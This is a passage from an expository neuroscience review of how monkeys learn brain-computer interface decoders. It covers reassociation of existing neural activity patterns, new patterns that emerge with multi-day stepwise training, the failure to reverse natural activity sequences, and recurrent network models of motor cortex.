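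Reassociation also explains why the monkeys weren't faster. Golub and colleagues converted each predicted set of patterns into a time to reach the target. Realignment would have made the monkeys much faster than they were, and rescaling slightly faster. The times predicted by reassociation did not differ significantly from the real ones (P = 0.46). Nearly all of the monkeys' improvement came from aiming the cursor better, and the push at each time step hardly grew. An animal choosing the most useful patterns from a fixed set would be expected to improve this way, like the monkey in the two-factor example that has the direction right but is stuck at a quarter of the speed. The speeds reassociation predicted at single time steps did differ significantly from the recorded ones, though by much less than those predicted by realignment.

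A small amount of realignment might have produced the same improvement without visibly changing the repertoire. To match the monkeys' performance, each cloud would have needed to move only about 15 percent of the way to its fully realigned position. Golub and colleagues distinguished this from reassociation by examining each movement's cloud separately. A 15 percent move would leave the cloud for upward movements, for example, close to where it started, while reassociation can move it to a part of the repertoire previously used for another direction. The real clouds moved much further than they would have under partial realignment.

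Golub and colleagues ruled out an even simpler strategy, which they call subselection, in the same way. In subselection, a monkey would improve by dropping the patterns that no longer suit a movement and keeping the rest, so each cloud would shrink within its old borders. But the real clouds came to include patterns that the monkey had previously used for other movements.

### From a subspace to a bounded set

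The 2014 experiment showed that monkeys have trouble producing activity patterns outside the manifold within a day. These results show a tighter limit, because even inside the manifold the monkeys mostly stayed within their existing repertoire, which is a bounded set of patterns. If a new decoder relies on a direction in which that repertoire varies little, the monkey will move the cursor slowly however long it practises that day.

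In *Set in one's thoughts*, a commentary on the study, Galgali and Mante point out that a modest change would have been enough to make the cursor faster. The outside-manifold decoders had required new combinations of activity. Here the monkeys needed only to strengthen patterns they already produced, but they did not do so.

The monkeys may not have tried hard enough to expand their repertoire of neural activity patterns. In J's example session, the success rate had already returned to 100 percent, so better patterns would only have brought each reward about a second sooner. Galgali and Mante accept that this explanation can't be fully excluded, but note that the monkeys chose the reassociations that gave the most accurate movements, which suggests they were not indifferent. A more direct test comes from decoders that happened to suit the existing repertoire badly, which gave the monkeys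 more to gain from expanding it. Golub and colleagues found that the repertoire changed no more in those sessions than in others, and if anything slightly less (P = 0.02).

Long training could also have made the repertoire rigid, but the two monkeys with less training, L and N, showed no more sign of realignment or rescaling than J did. J had used baseline decoders for about 19 months before these experiments, L for roughly two months and N for roughly two and a half. The repertoire also did not become more rigid over the months of the study. Golub and colleagues acknowledge that it might have become fixed before the first session, and they think the same is probably true of the activity behind an adult's arm movements after years of use.

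The word "fixed" also needs qualification, because the repertoire in this analysis includes only the patterns that the neurons produced during one cursor task, while the monkey's arm lay still. The same neurons may produce other patterns during reaching.

The repertoire may not have been completely fixed even within a session. In all three monkeys, performance improved more in sessions where activity spread out a little more along the new decoder, as partial realignment predicts, but the trend was weak (P = 0.05 for J, 0.25 for L and 0.02 for N). Golub and colleagues suggest that two processes may run in parallel, with reassociation removing most of the error within hours and a much slower realignment adding new patterns over days or weeks. They also take the stable repertoire as evidence that the fast process changes the inputs to motor cortex rather than its internal connections, since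 new connections would probably have changed the repertoire. Later models develop this idea as re-aiming.

### Choosing among patterns that do the same thing

Even with a fixed repertoire, the monkey has choices, because only activity along two of the ten dimensions moves the cursor. Neuroscientists call activity along those two dimensions output-potent and activity along the other eight output-null. Two patterns with the same output-potent part move the cursor in the same way.

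Some researchers have proposed that the brain uses this freedom, for instance to prepare the next movement in output-null dimensions without disturbing the current one. How much it can do this depends on how independently output-null activity can vary. In *Constraints on neural redundancy*, Hennig, Golub and colleagues examined this in 42 within-manifold sessions from the same three monkeys. They formulated six rules for choosing among equivalent patterns and used each to predict the output-null activity that would accompany the monkey's actual cursor movements with the new decoder. When a rule relied on past activity, they used activity recorded with the baseline decoder.

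The errors below are averages across sessions. An error of 0 percent means the predicted and observed histograms match exactly, and 100 percent means they don't overlap at all.

| Rule for the output-null activity | Error |
|---|---|
| Use the fewest spikes | 73.2% |
| Use anything the neurons can produce, equally often | 56.6% |
| Stay as close as possible to one fixed pattern | 30.9% |
| Draw from all earlier activity, whatever the current push | 23.8% |
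| Reuse the activity for the same movement direction, correcting only the part that moves the cursor | 17.4% |
| Reuse the activity that earlier accompanied the same output-potent activity, equally often | 13.4% |

The last rule, which Hennig and colleagues call Fixed Distribution, had the lowest error in 41 of the 42 sessions. It also came fairly close to the best any rule could do, since using half of the observed data to predict the other half still gave an error of about 7 percent.

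In the two-factor example, the new decoder gives an output of 1 for both (−3, 2) and (1, 0). Suppose both patterns were in a monkey's repertoire, and (−3, 2) had occurred four times as often as (1, 0) with the baseline decoder. If only the repertoire were fixed, the monkey could stop using (−3, 2) and use (1, 0) every time. Under Fixed Distribution, the ratio would stay at four to one. Fixed Distribution is the stronger constraint because it fixes how often each pattern occurs for a given push, as well as which patterns can occur.

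Since eight of the ten dimensions are output-null for any one decoder, most are output-null for both the baseline and the new decoder, and there is little reason for activity along them to change. Hennig and colleagues therefore separately examined the two dimensions that moved the cursor under the baseline decoder but not under the new one. Variance there should have fallen sharply if the brain avoided unnecessary spikes, or risen if it stopped controlling dimensions that no longer mattered, as people seem to do with redundant combinations of muscles. It fell slightly, by about as much as Fixed Distribution predicts.

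The output-null dimensions are therefore poorly suited to computation that is kept separate from the output, at least over an hour or two. When a monkey changes its output-potent activity, the mixture of output-null activity changes too. The task may have made the rule more accurate, because the monkeys made about equally many movements in every direction with both decoders. Hennig and colleagues point out that an uneven set of targets would have changed how often each activity pattern occurred. They also leave open whether weeks of practice with one decoder would weaken the link between output-potent and output-null activity.

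### What remains after the old decoder returns

Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024), in *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex*, found that the monkeys' neural activity with the baseline decoder did not go back to what it had been in the morning, even after the after-effects wore off at the end of a session and the monkeys regained good control. They analysed 43 within-manifold sessions from the three monkeys, with eight targets in each, and skipped at least the first 50 trials after the baseline decoder returned so that performance could settle.

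Losey and colleagues calculated how much progress the neural activity in the first and final blocks would have made through the decoder the monkey had just learned. They call the final block's progress minus the first block's a memory trace. It was 14.5 millimetres per second for one example target and positive on average across all 344 targets (P = 2.5 × 10⁻⁸). Activity had therefore stayed partly suited to the learned decoder, even though that decoder was no longer in use and this gave the monkey no benefit.

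Progress rose for 218 of the targets, whereas random drift in the activity or the recordings should have raised it for some targets and lowered it for others, with no consistent gain. In the longer sessions, the trace lasted more than 200 trials after the return. The trace was clear in monkeys J and N, but monkey L's average did not differ significantly from zero. L had also learned less, and targets with more learning generally showed a larger trace. That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Losey and colleagues calculated both quantities by subtracting the same first-block progress, so any error in that number shifts both in the same direction.

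The trace did not seem to impair the monkeys' control with the baseline decoder. They reached most targets somewhat more slowly than in the first block, perhaps because they were tired or no longer thirsty. But the trace was larger for the 48 targets they reached at least as quickly as before than for the other 296. For targets with a positive trace, nearly all of the trace lay in dimensions that are output-null for the baseline decoder, where it could not affect the cursor.

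Losey and colleagues also report that the monkeys did not simply undo their learning. If they had, the average activity for a target would have moved back at 180 degrees to its outward path. The measured angles were significantly smaller than resampled data would give for a simple reversal. Losey and colleagues call the resulting activity a novel solution to the familiar task.

A "novel solution" is compatible with a fixed repertoire. Losey and colleagues measured the average activity for each target separately, within the ten-dimensional manifold. Under reassociation, those averages can change as long as the monkey still draws on the same overall set of patterns. By the end of the day, the monkey can therefore be using a new mixture of old patterns for a given target.

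The trace fits less well with the strict form of Fixed Distribution. The monkey is using the same decoder as in the morning and pushing the cursor in much the same way, yet the accompanying output-null activity has shifted. Hennig and colleagues' rule had an error of 13 percent where about 7 percent was achievable, which allows a modest shift of this kind. But they tested the rule between the first and second blocks of a session, and the trace appears in the third. Applying the repertoire-change measure to the third block would show whether the monkeys were still recombining old patterns or had begun to add new ones.

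## Learning decoders outside the manifold over several days

In the 2014 experiment, a monkey normally had a few hundred trials with a new decoder and got a different one the next day, so it could not develop any skill that takes longer than a session. In *New neural activity patterns emerge with long-term learning* (2019), Emily Oby and colleagues gave monkeys up to 16 days with a single outside-manifold decoder. According to the summary reproduced in Bownds's *Re-skilling the brain* (2019), the animals began to show new patterns of neural activity over several days, which enabled them to control the cursor.

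### Approaching the decoder in steps

*Method of Incremental Training to Create New Patterns of Physiological Control Signals* (2021), a patent application that evidently describes the same experiments, details the training. Two monkeys, L and N, did the centre-out task with about 90 units. The experimenters estimated the manifold and made the decoders much as Sadtler and colleagues had done, but in the multi-day experiments they did so only on the first day. After that day, they also kept the voltage thresholds that define the units fixed, so that a decoder would keep reading the same electrodes in the same way.

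In many of the experiments, the monkeys did not have to learn the new decoder in one jump. The experimenters mixed it with the baseline decoder:

B_step = (1 − a/5) B + (a/5) B_outside, with a = 1, 2, 3, 4 and then 4.5

In the earlier three-neuron example, the baseline decoder weights the neurons by (1, 1, 0)/√2 and an outside-manifold decoder weights them by (1, 0, 1)/√2. The weights are (1, 0.8, 0.2)/√2 at step 1, which is almost the baseline decoder, and (1, 0.2, 0.8)/√2 at step 4. In the early steps, the monkey's old activity patterns still work well enough to earn juice, and a small change in them visibly improves performance. The experimenters added the half step at 4.5 to keep the monkeys trying.

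Monkey N moved to the next step once it had succeeded on at least 80 percent of the previous 40 trials and its reaching times had levelled off. Monkey L tended to give up when the task was hard, and the experimenters feared that a fixed criterion would disrupt its learning, so they moved it on when they judged that it was performing well. From the second day, L usually started at step 3 and worked up from there. N began its second day with 40 trials of the full decoder and then went to step 1, but on later days it also usually started at step 3. After reaching the full decoder, L kept practising for an average of 4.5 more days and N for an average of 2.8.

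The experimenters also ran comparison experiments without the steps, within one day, or both. The table gives the number of experiments of each kind.

| Decoder and training | Monkey L | Monkey N |
|---|---|---|
| Outside-manifold, several days, in steps | 9 (7 to 16 days each) | 6 (6 to 11 days each) |
| Outside-manifold, several days, no steps | 6 (3 to 7 days each) | 5 (5 days each) |
| Outside-manifold, one day, in steps | 12 | 15 |
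| Outside-manifold, one day, no steps | 13 | 8 |
| Within-manifold, one day | 11 | 11 |

### How much control came back

Oby and colleagues measured performance by the reward rate, the number of successful trials per unit of time under the monkey's control. The amount of learning is

(reward rate now − reward rate just after the switch) / (baseline reward rate − reward rate just after the switch)

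If a monkey earns 30 rewards a minute with the baseline decoder, 6 just after the switch and 18 later, it has recovered half of what it lost, (18 − 6)/(30 − 6). Each experiment's score came from the best 40 consecutive trials on the best day.

The monkeys learned when they trained in steps over several days, but not when they went through the same steps in one day. Training for several days on the full decoder, without steps, gave inconsistent results. The application shows the scores as histograms and gives no averages in its text. It describes learning as gradual and attributes the day-to-day dips and rebounds to some mixture of normal skill learning, the monkeys' motivation and unstable recordings.

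Recovery was also uneven across the eight targets. The monkeys commonly had a very low success rate for some of them, which is one reason the experimenters chose a score based on overall reward rate. A monkey could therefore get a decent score while still failing to reach part of the screen. As in 2014, none of the decoders lay entirely outside the manifold, so the experiments don't show whether a monkey could ever learn one that did.

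Taking the best 40 trials favours the longer experiments, because they offer more chances for a lucky run. Oby and colleagues checked this by scoring only the first day on which the monkey saw the full decoder after the steps, and then only the last day. Both checks gave similar results.

The experiments with steps also lasted longer, so the advantage of the steps is harder to isolate. But time with the full decoder can't explain it. Without steps, monkey N practised the full decoder for five days, or about 2,200 trials. With steps, it had one day of exposure to that decoder at the start and about three more at the end, yet it learned more reliably. The steps probably helped, although the extra days with the intermediate decoders may have helped simply as practice.

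It is also unclear whether learning requires several nights between sessions or only more trials, because the multi-day experiments gave the monkeys both. In the one-day experiments, the experimenters moved the monkeys to the next step on a fixed schedule, regardless of performance, with 40 trials at each of the first two steps, 80 at each of the next two and at most 160 at the half step.

### Detecting a new pattern

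Because the decoders partly overlapped the manifold, better cursor control does not by itself show that the neurons produced new activity patterns. Searching for new patterns directly in ninety dimensions is also difficult, because a few thousand samples leave nearly all of the space empty and almost any later sample would look new.

Oby and colleagues looked for new activity patterns in the two dimensions that move the cursor. For every pattern recorded with the baseline decoder, they calculated the push it would have given the cursor through the new decoder. They plotted these pushes as points on a plane, trimmed the outermost 5 percent, drew the smallest convex polygon around the rest, and called its edge the speed limit. If a monkey's later push fell beyond this edge, the monkey must have used a pattern outside its earlier repertoire.

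Suppose that three neurons have only ever produced patterns of the form (a, a, b), with a and b between −2 and 2. Through the decoder (1, 0, 1)/√2, the largest push they can give is (2 + 2)/√2, or about 2.8. A push of 3.5 is then proof of a new pattern, but not of any particular one:

- (2.5, 2.5, 2.5) gives a push of 3.5 and still has the form (a, a, b). The neurons have become more active but vary together as before, so the pattern is outside the old repertoire and inside the manifold.
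- (3, 1, 2) also gives a push of 3.5, but neurons 1 and 2 no longer match, so this pattern lies outside the manifold as well.

The test can miss new patterns. For example, the pattern (1, −1, 0) also breaks the rule, but the test would miss it because it gives a push of only 0.7.

Over the days of training, the monkeys exceeded the speed limit for many of the targets, and the proportion of new patterns rose significantly. The pushes also moved further beyond the line as training went on. They would have stayed at about the same distance from it if the monkeys had simply revisited, more often, the 5 percent of old patterns that the trimming had left beyond the line. The result also held when the experimenters trimmed only 2 percent of the points, or none.

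Unstable recordings are a more serious worry in an experiment that lasts up to 16 days. If an electrode starts to pick up a different cell, the population can seem to produce new patterns when only the sample has changed. But the monkeys' new patterns tended to push the cursor towards the target, and drift should not favour that direction.

Oby and colleagues separated the two kinds of new pattern by splitting each pattern into a part inside the manifold and a part outside it, then calculating how far each part pushed the cursor towards the target. For (3, 1, 2), the inside part, (2, 2, 2), contributes 2.8, and the outside part, (1, −1, 0), contributes the remaining 0.7. For some targets, the monkeys improved mostly by extending their activity inside the manifold, and for others mostly by leaving it. Sometimes one part pushed the cursor away from the target, but the other more than made up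 for it.

Over several days, the monkeys overcame two limits seen within single sessions. They broke the old correlations between neurons, which monkeys had mostly failed to do in the 2014 study. They also added new activity patterns inside the manifold. Golub and colleagues had found no such expansion within a session, even when new patterns would have improved performance. The multi-day result fits their suggestion that a slow process adds patterns while a fast one rearranges the existing ones.

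### Whether the new patterns caused the improvement

The experimenters then checked whether the new patterns produced the skill or only accompanied it. They used the decoder to calculate each pattern's progress, the measure Golub and colleagues had used for how strongly a pattern pushes the cursor towards the target, and compared each day with the first.

Progress increased over the days of training, and more so when the patterns lay further beyond the speed limit (r = 0.40, P = 0.0002). The distance beyond the limit accounts for about a sixth of the variation in progress (r² = 0.16). Part of this correlation arises because both measures are calculated from the same set of pushes. The P value also overstates the evidence if it was calculated as though each day of an experiment were independent of the day before.

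However, the causal claim doesn't depend much on the correlation. A push beyond the speed limit and towards the target helps the monkey, and by construction only a new pattern could have produced it. The correlation shows that the new patterns were useful often enough to matter. The monkeys presumably also improved by finding better uses for old patterns, so the application credits the new ones with only part of the gain.

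The argument covers only the step from the recorded units to the cursor and doesn't explain why the units began to behave differently. Connections within motor cortex may have changed. *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* found that when mice learned a BCI task, neurons whose activity became more correlated then influenced each other slightly more strongly. Alternatively, the monkeys may have found new combinations of upstream commands, as later re-aiming models propose. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* applies the same stepwise training to a simulated network, where the modeller can see which connections change.

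### A scrambled decoder learned without steps

Ganguly and Carmena's 2009 result with a shuffled decoder is hard to explain if outside-manifold learning needs carefully graded steps. Their monkey used the complete shuffled decoder from the first day and had mastered it by the third. It averaged 2.5 seconds per target, close to its 2.3 and 2.4 seconds with two ordinary decoders fitted to real arm movements. It had learned one of those over 19 days and was on its fourth day with the other.

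Ganguly and Carmena did not estimate a manifold, so how much of their decoder lay outside it is unknown. A rough calculation suggests that much of it did. In a space of 41 units, a random direction has on average 10/41 of its squared length inside a given ten-dimensional subspace. Activity confined to a ten-dimensional manifold would therefore drive the cursor along such a direction about half as strongly as activity of the same size aligned with it. That may still be enough, because the monkey had ten seconds to reach a target only seven centimetres away. It might have done so by learning which of its old activity patterns to use.

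The number of units may also matter, because fewer units have fewer correlations to break. Ganguly and Carmena's shuffled decoder used fewer than half as many units as Oby and colleagues' decoders. *Neuronal Activity Distributed in Multiple Cortical Areas during Voluntary Control* describes an extreme case, in which monkeys controlled a cursor with just four units, each assigned arbitrarily to one direction. Nearly all of the units also active in a joystick task changed their preferred directions, mostly towards the assigned ones. Re-aiming would have shifted the wider population coherently, but such a shift appeared in only one of eight assignments. Single units can evidently change a good deal when only a few control the cursor.

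A simpler explanation may be that the 2009 monkey was lucky. Oby and colleagues found that learning without steps was inconsistent, so it sometimes worked, and Ganguly and Carmena report one shuffled decoder in one animal. In a more recent study, *Rhesus monkeys learn to control a directional-key inspired brain machine interface*, two monkeys practised an unfamiliar decoder for about a week. Their cursor paths became straighter and their activity varied more along the directions that the decoder read, but they did not reach high accuracy.

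The 2009 experiments establish that a decoder must stay fixed for learning to build up over days. When Ganguly and Carmena refitted an ordinary decoder every morning, performance varied from day to day and the neurons' directional preferences never stabilized. The refitted decoders predicted arm movements about equally well and differed only in the weights they gave each neuron, yet swapping one for another disrupted a practised monkey's control. Restoring the old decoder immediately brought the skill back.

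Oby and colleagues changed the decoder much more often than that, and their monkeys still learned. This was probably because every change led towards the same final decoder, so what a monkey learned at one step remained useful at the next. A daily refit changes the weights in no consistent direction, so the monkey has to correct part of what it learned the day before.

### New patterns within a session of reaching

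In all these experiments, the monkeys learned to move a cursor while their arm rested, which is an unusual task for motor cortex. They may produce new neural patterns more easily during ordinary movement. In *Cortical preparatory activity indexes learned motor memories*, Sun, O'Shea and colleagues (2022) trained two monkeys to reach while holding a robotic device. For one target, the device pushed the hand sideways with a force proportional to the hand's speed, called a curl field. The monkeys veered off course at first, then learned to push back, typically in fewer than 200 trials.

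The researchers recorded from primary motor cortex and the neighbouring dorsal premotor cortex. They found that the activity just before each reach changed during learning.

In the dimensions that predicted the force of the coming movement, the activity for the trained target rotated towards the activity for a neighbouring target on the side opposite to the push, so the monkey was in effect preparing to reach slightly to that side. The activity rotated less for targets close to the trained one and not at all for distant ones, and the monkeys' forces changed in the same pattern. This closely resembles the reassociation that Golub and colleagues found with within-manifold decoders.

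Along a dimension perpendicular to these, the activity for all twelve targets moved by about the same amount in the same direction, even for targets at which the monkey's movements had not changed. Sun and colleagues call this a uniform shift. It took the activity outside the repertoire recorded before learning, by Golub and colleagues' measure of repertoire change. The shift did not appear when the device gave the hand random pushes of similar strength that the monkey could not learn to predict, so it was not just a response to being pushed. It also did not appear when the monkeys learned a visuomotor rotation, in which the cursor moves at a fixed angle to the hand and re-aiming is enough to compensate.

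After the curl field was removed and the monkeys had made hundreds of normal reaches, their movements and the force-related activity had returned to where they started, but the shift remained. The monkeys then relearned the same field faster than they had learned it the first time. Opposite fields at one target produced shifts in nearly opposite directions, and fields at targets 90 degrees apart produced nearly perpendicular shifts. Sun and colleagues propose that the shift works as an index that keeps the memory of each field separate. Losey and colleagues' memory trace also persisted, mostly in dimensions that did not affect the current movement.

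So motor cortex can produce activity outside its recent repertoire within an hour or two, and the limit in the BCI experiments does not apply to all new activity. But the uniform shift is much less demanding than learning an outside-manifold decoder. It moves the activity for every target by the same amount, which a single steady input might achieve, whereas an outside-manifold decoder requires different new patterns for different targets. The shift also lies in dimensions where it need not change the force of the movement. In the dimensions that did predict force, the monkeys adapted by reusing activity from neighbouring targets, even though they were using their own arms. Sun and colleagues also did not test whether the shifted activity lay outside the intrinsic manifold as well as outside the repertoire.

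This makes the BCI task a less likely explanation than speed. In both settings, the activity that controls the output changed within a session mainly by reassociation, and only Oby and colleagues' longer training clearly added new patterns that moved the cursor. The steps made such learning more reliable but were not strictly necessary. In all of this work, though, "new" means only that a pattern was absent from earlier recordings. Oby and colleagues compared later activity with about 200 trials of cursor control on the first day, and Sun and colleagues compared it with reaches made earlier in the experiment. The monkeys might have produced some of the same patterns outside the recordings, while climbing or feeding.

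## Can monkeys change the order in which activity patterns occur?

The BCI experiments described so far tested which activity patterns monkeys could produce, but not whether they could change the order of those patterns, and their main measures would not have detected such a change. If we shuffled a morning's 45-millisecond samples in time, factor analysis would return the same manifold, because the averages and covariances of the spike counts would not change. Golub and colleagues' measure of repertoire change would also stay the same, because it depends only on distances between patterns. The monkeys also had little reason to change the order, because their decoders added up many small pushes to the cursor, and the same pushes in a different order bring it to roughly the same place.

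In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025), Emily Oby and colleagues tested whether monkeys with a fixed repertoire of activity patterns can still produce them in any order. They rewarded monkeys for running through a natural sequence of motor cortex activity backwards, and the monkeys could not do it within an hour or two.

### Trajectories and flow fields

The path that a population's state traces through neural space is called a neural trajectory. Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied sensorimotor control*, describe such paths with an equation that has one term for the population itself and one for its inputs. Written for the factors z, and without the constant that sets the time scale, it is

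dz/dt = f(z) + s

The left side is how fast and in what direction the state is moving. The function f gives the change that connections within the population produce from the present state, and s is the input from elsewhere in the brain. If we draw f(z) as an arrow at every point of the manifold, we get a flow field, like a map of the currents in a lake. Without input, the state follows the arrows.

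Suppose there are two factors and f(z) = (−z₂, z₁). At (1, 0) the arrow is (0, 1), and at (0, 1) it is (−1, 0). The state therefore circles anticlockwise through (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A clockwise circle would pass through the same patterns in reverse order, but it would go against the arrows.

To send the state clockwise at the same speed, the input has to cancel the flow and then push equally hard the other way, so s = −2f(z). This input is (0, −2) at (1, 0) but (2, 0) at (0, 1), so it has to turn along with the activity. A steady input can't reverse the rotation. Adding (0, −2) everywhere moves the centre of the circle to (2, 0), but the state still turns anticlockwise around it. (The uniform shift that Sun and colleagues found during reaching could come from a steady input of this kind.) Slowing the activity takes a much smaller input than reversing it. An input of −½f(z)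 halves its speed, and −f(z) stops it.

### How connections could fix the order

The idea that networks of neurons have one-way paths comes from models. Pecchia's *The one-way paths of neural population activity*, a Carnegie Mellon University account of the 2025 experiment, traces the idea to Hopfield, whose networks make decisions or store memories by running through stereotyped sequences of activity.

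A simple model shows how the same connections can produce both a manifold and a direction of travel within it. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, describe networks whose connection matrix is W = UVᵀ, where U and V have one row per neuron but only a few columns. In a linear version, where r is the list of the neurons' activities and each neuron's activity fades unless the others sustain it, the rule is

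dr/dt = −r + UVᵀr

The connections can push activity only along the columns of U, so those columns span the manifold. Substituting r = Uz gives the flow inside it:

dz/dt = (VᵀU − I)z

If VᵀU has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), subtracting the identity matrix I leaves (0, −1) and (1, 0), which produces the anticlockwise flow in the example above. If V changes so that the rows become (1, 1) and (−1, 1), the activity circles clockwise in the same manifold. The manifold alone therefore doesn't determine the order. In this network, changing the connections or supplying the turning input can reverse the order, and an animal that can do neither can't reverse it.

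### Asking for the path backwards

Alan Degenhart, one of the researchers, tells Pecchia that if connections shape how activity evolves, animals should find it difficult to change the sequence. The University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025) describes a test in which rhesus monkeys watched a cursor that showed their own neural activity live, so a sequence of patterns appeared as a path. The experimenters prompted them to move the cursor along paths that followed the natural sequence and along others that ran backwards or sideways to it. The monkeys could see what violating the sequence would look like, and they would earn a reward for doing it.

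The screen shows only two dimensions of the neural activity, but two are enough to detect a failure to reverse it. If a monkey reversed its whole neural trajectory, every two-dimensional view of it would also run backwards. So a monkey that can't reverse the path on the screen hasn't reversed the path in neural space. A success would have been harder to interpret, because the visible path could run backwards while activity in the hidden dimensions did not.

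The backward path is also a cleaner test of reordering than a sideways one, because an exact reversal uses only patterns that the monkey has just produced in the forward direction. A sideways path may require patterns in parts of the manifold where activity rarely occurs, so a monkey might fail because it lacks those patterns rather than because it can't reorder them.

The monkeys were unable to change the sequences. The University of Pittsburgh calls doing so "nearly impossible", even after extended practice, which leaves room for small deviations. Neither university's account gives a figure for the size of any deviations. In Pecchia, Byron Yu, one of the study's leaders, describes the sequences as "obligatory on a one-to-two-hour timescale".

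That time limit matters because a new order may take days of training to learn, as new patterns did. Yu says a change in the sequences would presumably mean the animal had learned a new skill or was performing a new computation. In *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, a commentary on the study, Orsborn (2025) similarly writes only that the dynamics "cannot change rapidly".

Poor motivation is difficult to rule out from the path alone. The reward gave the monkeys a reason to try, but a monkey would probably fall back on its natural sequence whether it gave up on the backward path or tried hard and couldn't reverse the sequence. The concern is reasonable because monkey L tended to give up on hard tasks.

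Unfamiliarity with the backward path is a less likely explanation. Every within-manifold decoder was also new to the monkeys, yet they usually improved with these decoders in a single session. If unfamiliarity were the only obstacle, one or two hours of practice with live feedback should have produced at least a partial reversal.

### A tighter limit than the manifold

Unlike the outside-manifold decoders of 2014, the attempted reversal required only patterns inside the manifold, which the monkeys had already produced when moving in the forward direction. Neither the limits of the manifold nor the fixed repertoire can therefore explain this failure. A neural population can be able to produce every pattern a task requires, but not in the required order.

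This doesn't conflict with the monkeys' success at reassociation. In the flow-field account, a monkey can reuse a familiar sequence of activity for a new target by choosing where in the flow to start, but it can't reverse the sequence in an afternoon. On this view, reassociation was quick partly because it kept each sequence in its usual order, although Golub and colleagues did not test that.

The flow may also help explain why monkeys found some within-manifold decoders much harder than others. In *Feedback control of recurrent circuits imposes dynamical constraints on learning*, Gurnani trained simulated networks on similar decoders and compared decoders of the same kind. Geometric features did not predict the differences within each kind. Features of the flow accounted for only 19 percent of the variation in learning speed and 30 percent of the variation in success rate. Later models connect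 these features to controllability.

### Connections in motor cortex, or inputs to it?

Pecchia reports the failure as support for the view that constraints in the underlying circuitry produce the sequences. Almani and colleagues likewise write that network connectivity constrains how activity evolves over time, and cite recent BCI work as a demonstration. But a recording from motor cortex gives only dz/dt, the sum of the flow and the input, so we can't tell from it alone whether the flow or the input sets the order.

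In the circular example, the flow alone moved the state around the circle. Suppose instead that the population's own connections only make its activity fade, so f(z) = −z. An upstream area can drive the state around the same anticlockwise circle if it sends (1, 1) when the state is at (1, 0), then (−1, 1) when it is at (0, 1), and so on. An electrode array in motor cortex would record the same trajectory in both cases. In the second circuit, the monkey fails because it can't get the upstream area to send its signals in a different order.

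Several findings suggest that inputs do shape the activity during a movement. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*, recorded from the motor cortex of two men who had lost the use of their hands after spinal cord injuries. (A BMI, or brain-machine interface, is another name for a BCI.) The men moved a cursor to eight targets, either quickly or with a decoder that responded more weakly to their activity, which meant they had to sustain the effort for longer. One man took an average of 0.43 seconds in the fast version and 1.91 in the slow one, and the other took 0.79 and 2.07.

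Activity started similarly in the fast and slow versions. It changed rapidly at the start of a movement, but then its rate of change dropped by about 92 percent, to near its resting level, while the cursor was still travelling. The researchers could still decode the target from the activity, so the men had not stopped trying. The two versions diverged mainly in this later phase. The second man showed the same overall pattern when fast and slow trials came in an unpredictable order, and when the distance to the target, rather than the decoder, determined the duration.

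Yin and colleagues then asked whether one flow field could account for both versions without any input. A single linear flow fit the later phase poorly. When they fitted a model that could switch between several linear flows, it consistently used only two, one for the start and one for the slow phase. With three or more, it switched between them erratically and did not produce separate flows for fast and slow movements. They conclude that the remaining differences are consistent with inputs from outside the recorded area, but acknowledge that their model doesn't cover every nonlinear flow.

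In the preprint of the study, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2025) suggested that there are "no constraints on the dynamical trajectories" between points on the manifold. That would contradict the monkey result, but their data don't support so broad a claim. The men lingered on a path, and activity that slows down or pauses still passes through its patterns in the same order. In the circular example, stopping the activity takes half as much input as reversing it at full speed. Bayones and colleagues review a network model that works in a similar way. Jing Wang and colleagues (2018) trained it to produce time intervals of different lengths, as monkeys did in their experiment. The strength of its input set how fast the activity moved, while its recurrent connections fixed the path. A network like that could explain why the men could pause their activity but the monkeys couldn't reverse theirs.

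Schwartz, Mao and Hasse (2026), in *Continuous input drives motor cortical dynamics during reaching*, give inputs a larger role. They built networks that combined artificial connections with recorded firing rates. The networks reproduced the activity of individual neurons and the population's abrupt changes of state during a reach. In these networks, bursts of outside input produced those changes, rather than internal processing. This shows that inputs could determine the sequence in motor cortex, but not that they do, and the study concerns arm movements rather than a BCI.

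If inputs matter this much, a monkey might fail to reverse its activity because the necessary input can't arrive in time. Suppose the activity circles once per second and the corrective input is based on the state 150 milliseconds earlier. The input then points 54 degrees away from the right direction. A full-speed reversal needs a push of 2 units, where 1 unit is enough to cancel the normal flow. At this angle, only about 1.2 units of the push act against the flow, so the state moves backwards at less than a fifth of its normal speed. The push also has a sideways component of about 1.6 units, which moves the state off the circle. A brain that could predict its own activity might compensate for the delay, but it would have to learn a new prediction first, and that could take longer than an afternoon.

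These explanations all allow for a real limit on what the monkey can do that day, and all may involve wiring somewhere. The upstream areas have their own connections, and many of these areas form loops with motor cortex. It is uncertain whether the connections within motor cortex are enough to enforce the order. Longer training wouldn't settle this, since both connections and inputs can change over days. It would be better to record from the areas that project to motor cortex while a monkey attempts the reversal. If their signals changed substantially but the sequence in motor cortex stayed the same, the local connections would be the likelier cause. If the signals also kept their usual order, the limit would probably lie upstream or in the loop between the areas.

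## Models in which learning changes the connections inside motor cortex

Modellers can hold a simulated network's inputs fixed, let only its internal connections change, and test whether some decoders are harder to learn than others, as they were for the monkeys. These networks can usually learn both within-manifold and outside-manifold decoders if the learning rule receives an accurate error signal for every neuron. Modellers have to add a further limit to reproduce the monkeys' difficulty with outside-manifold decoders, and they disagree about what that limit is.

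### Rebuilding the experiment in a network

A recurrent neural network is a set of simulated neurons that send signals to one another, so activity at one moment helps to determine activity at the next. In *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*, Barbara Feulner and Claudia Clopath use 800 such units to stand in for motor cortex. Each unit follows the rule

τ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ rⱼ + sᵢ

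where xᵢ is the internal state of unit i, rⱼ is the firing rate of unit j, Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from j to i, and sᵢ is the input from outside. The time constant τ is 0.1 seconds. Each unit receives connections from about a tenth of the others, with random strengths at first. A brief input pulse, different for each of six targets, starts every trial.

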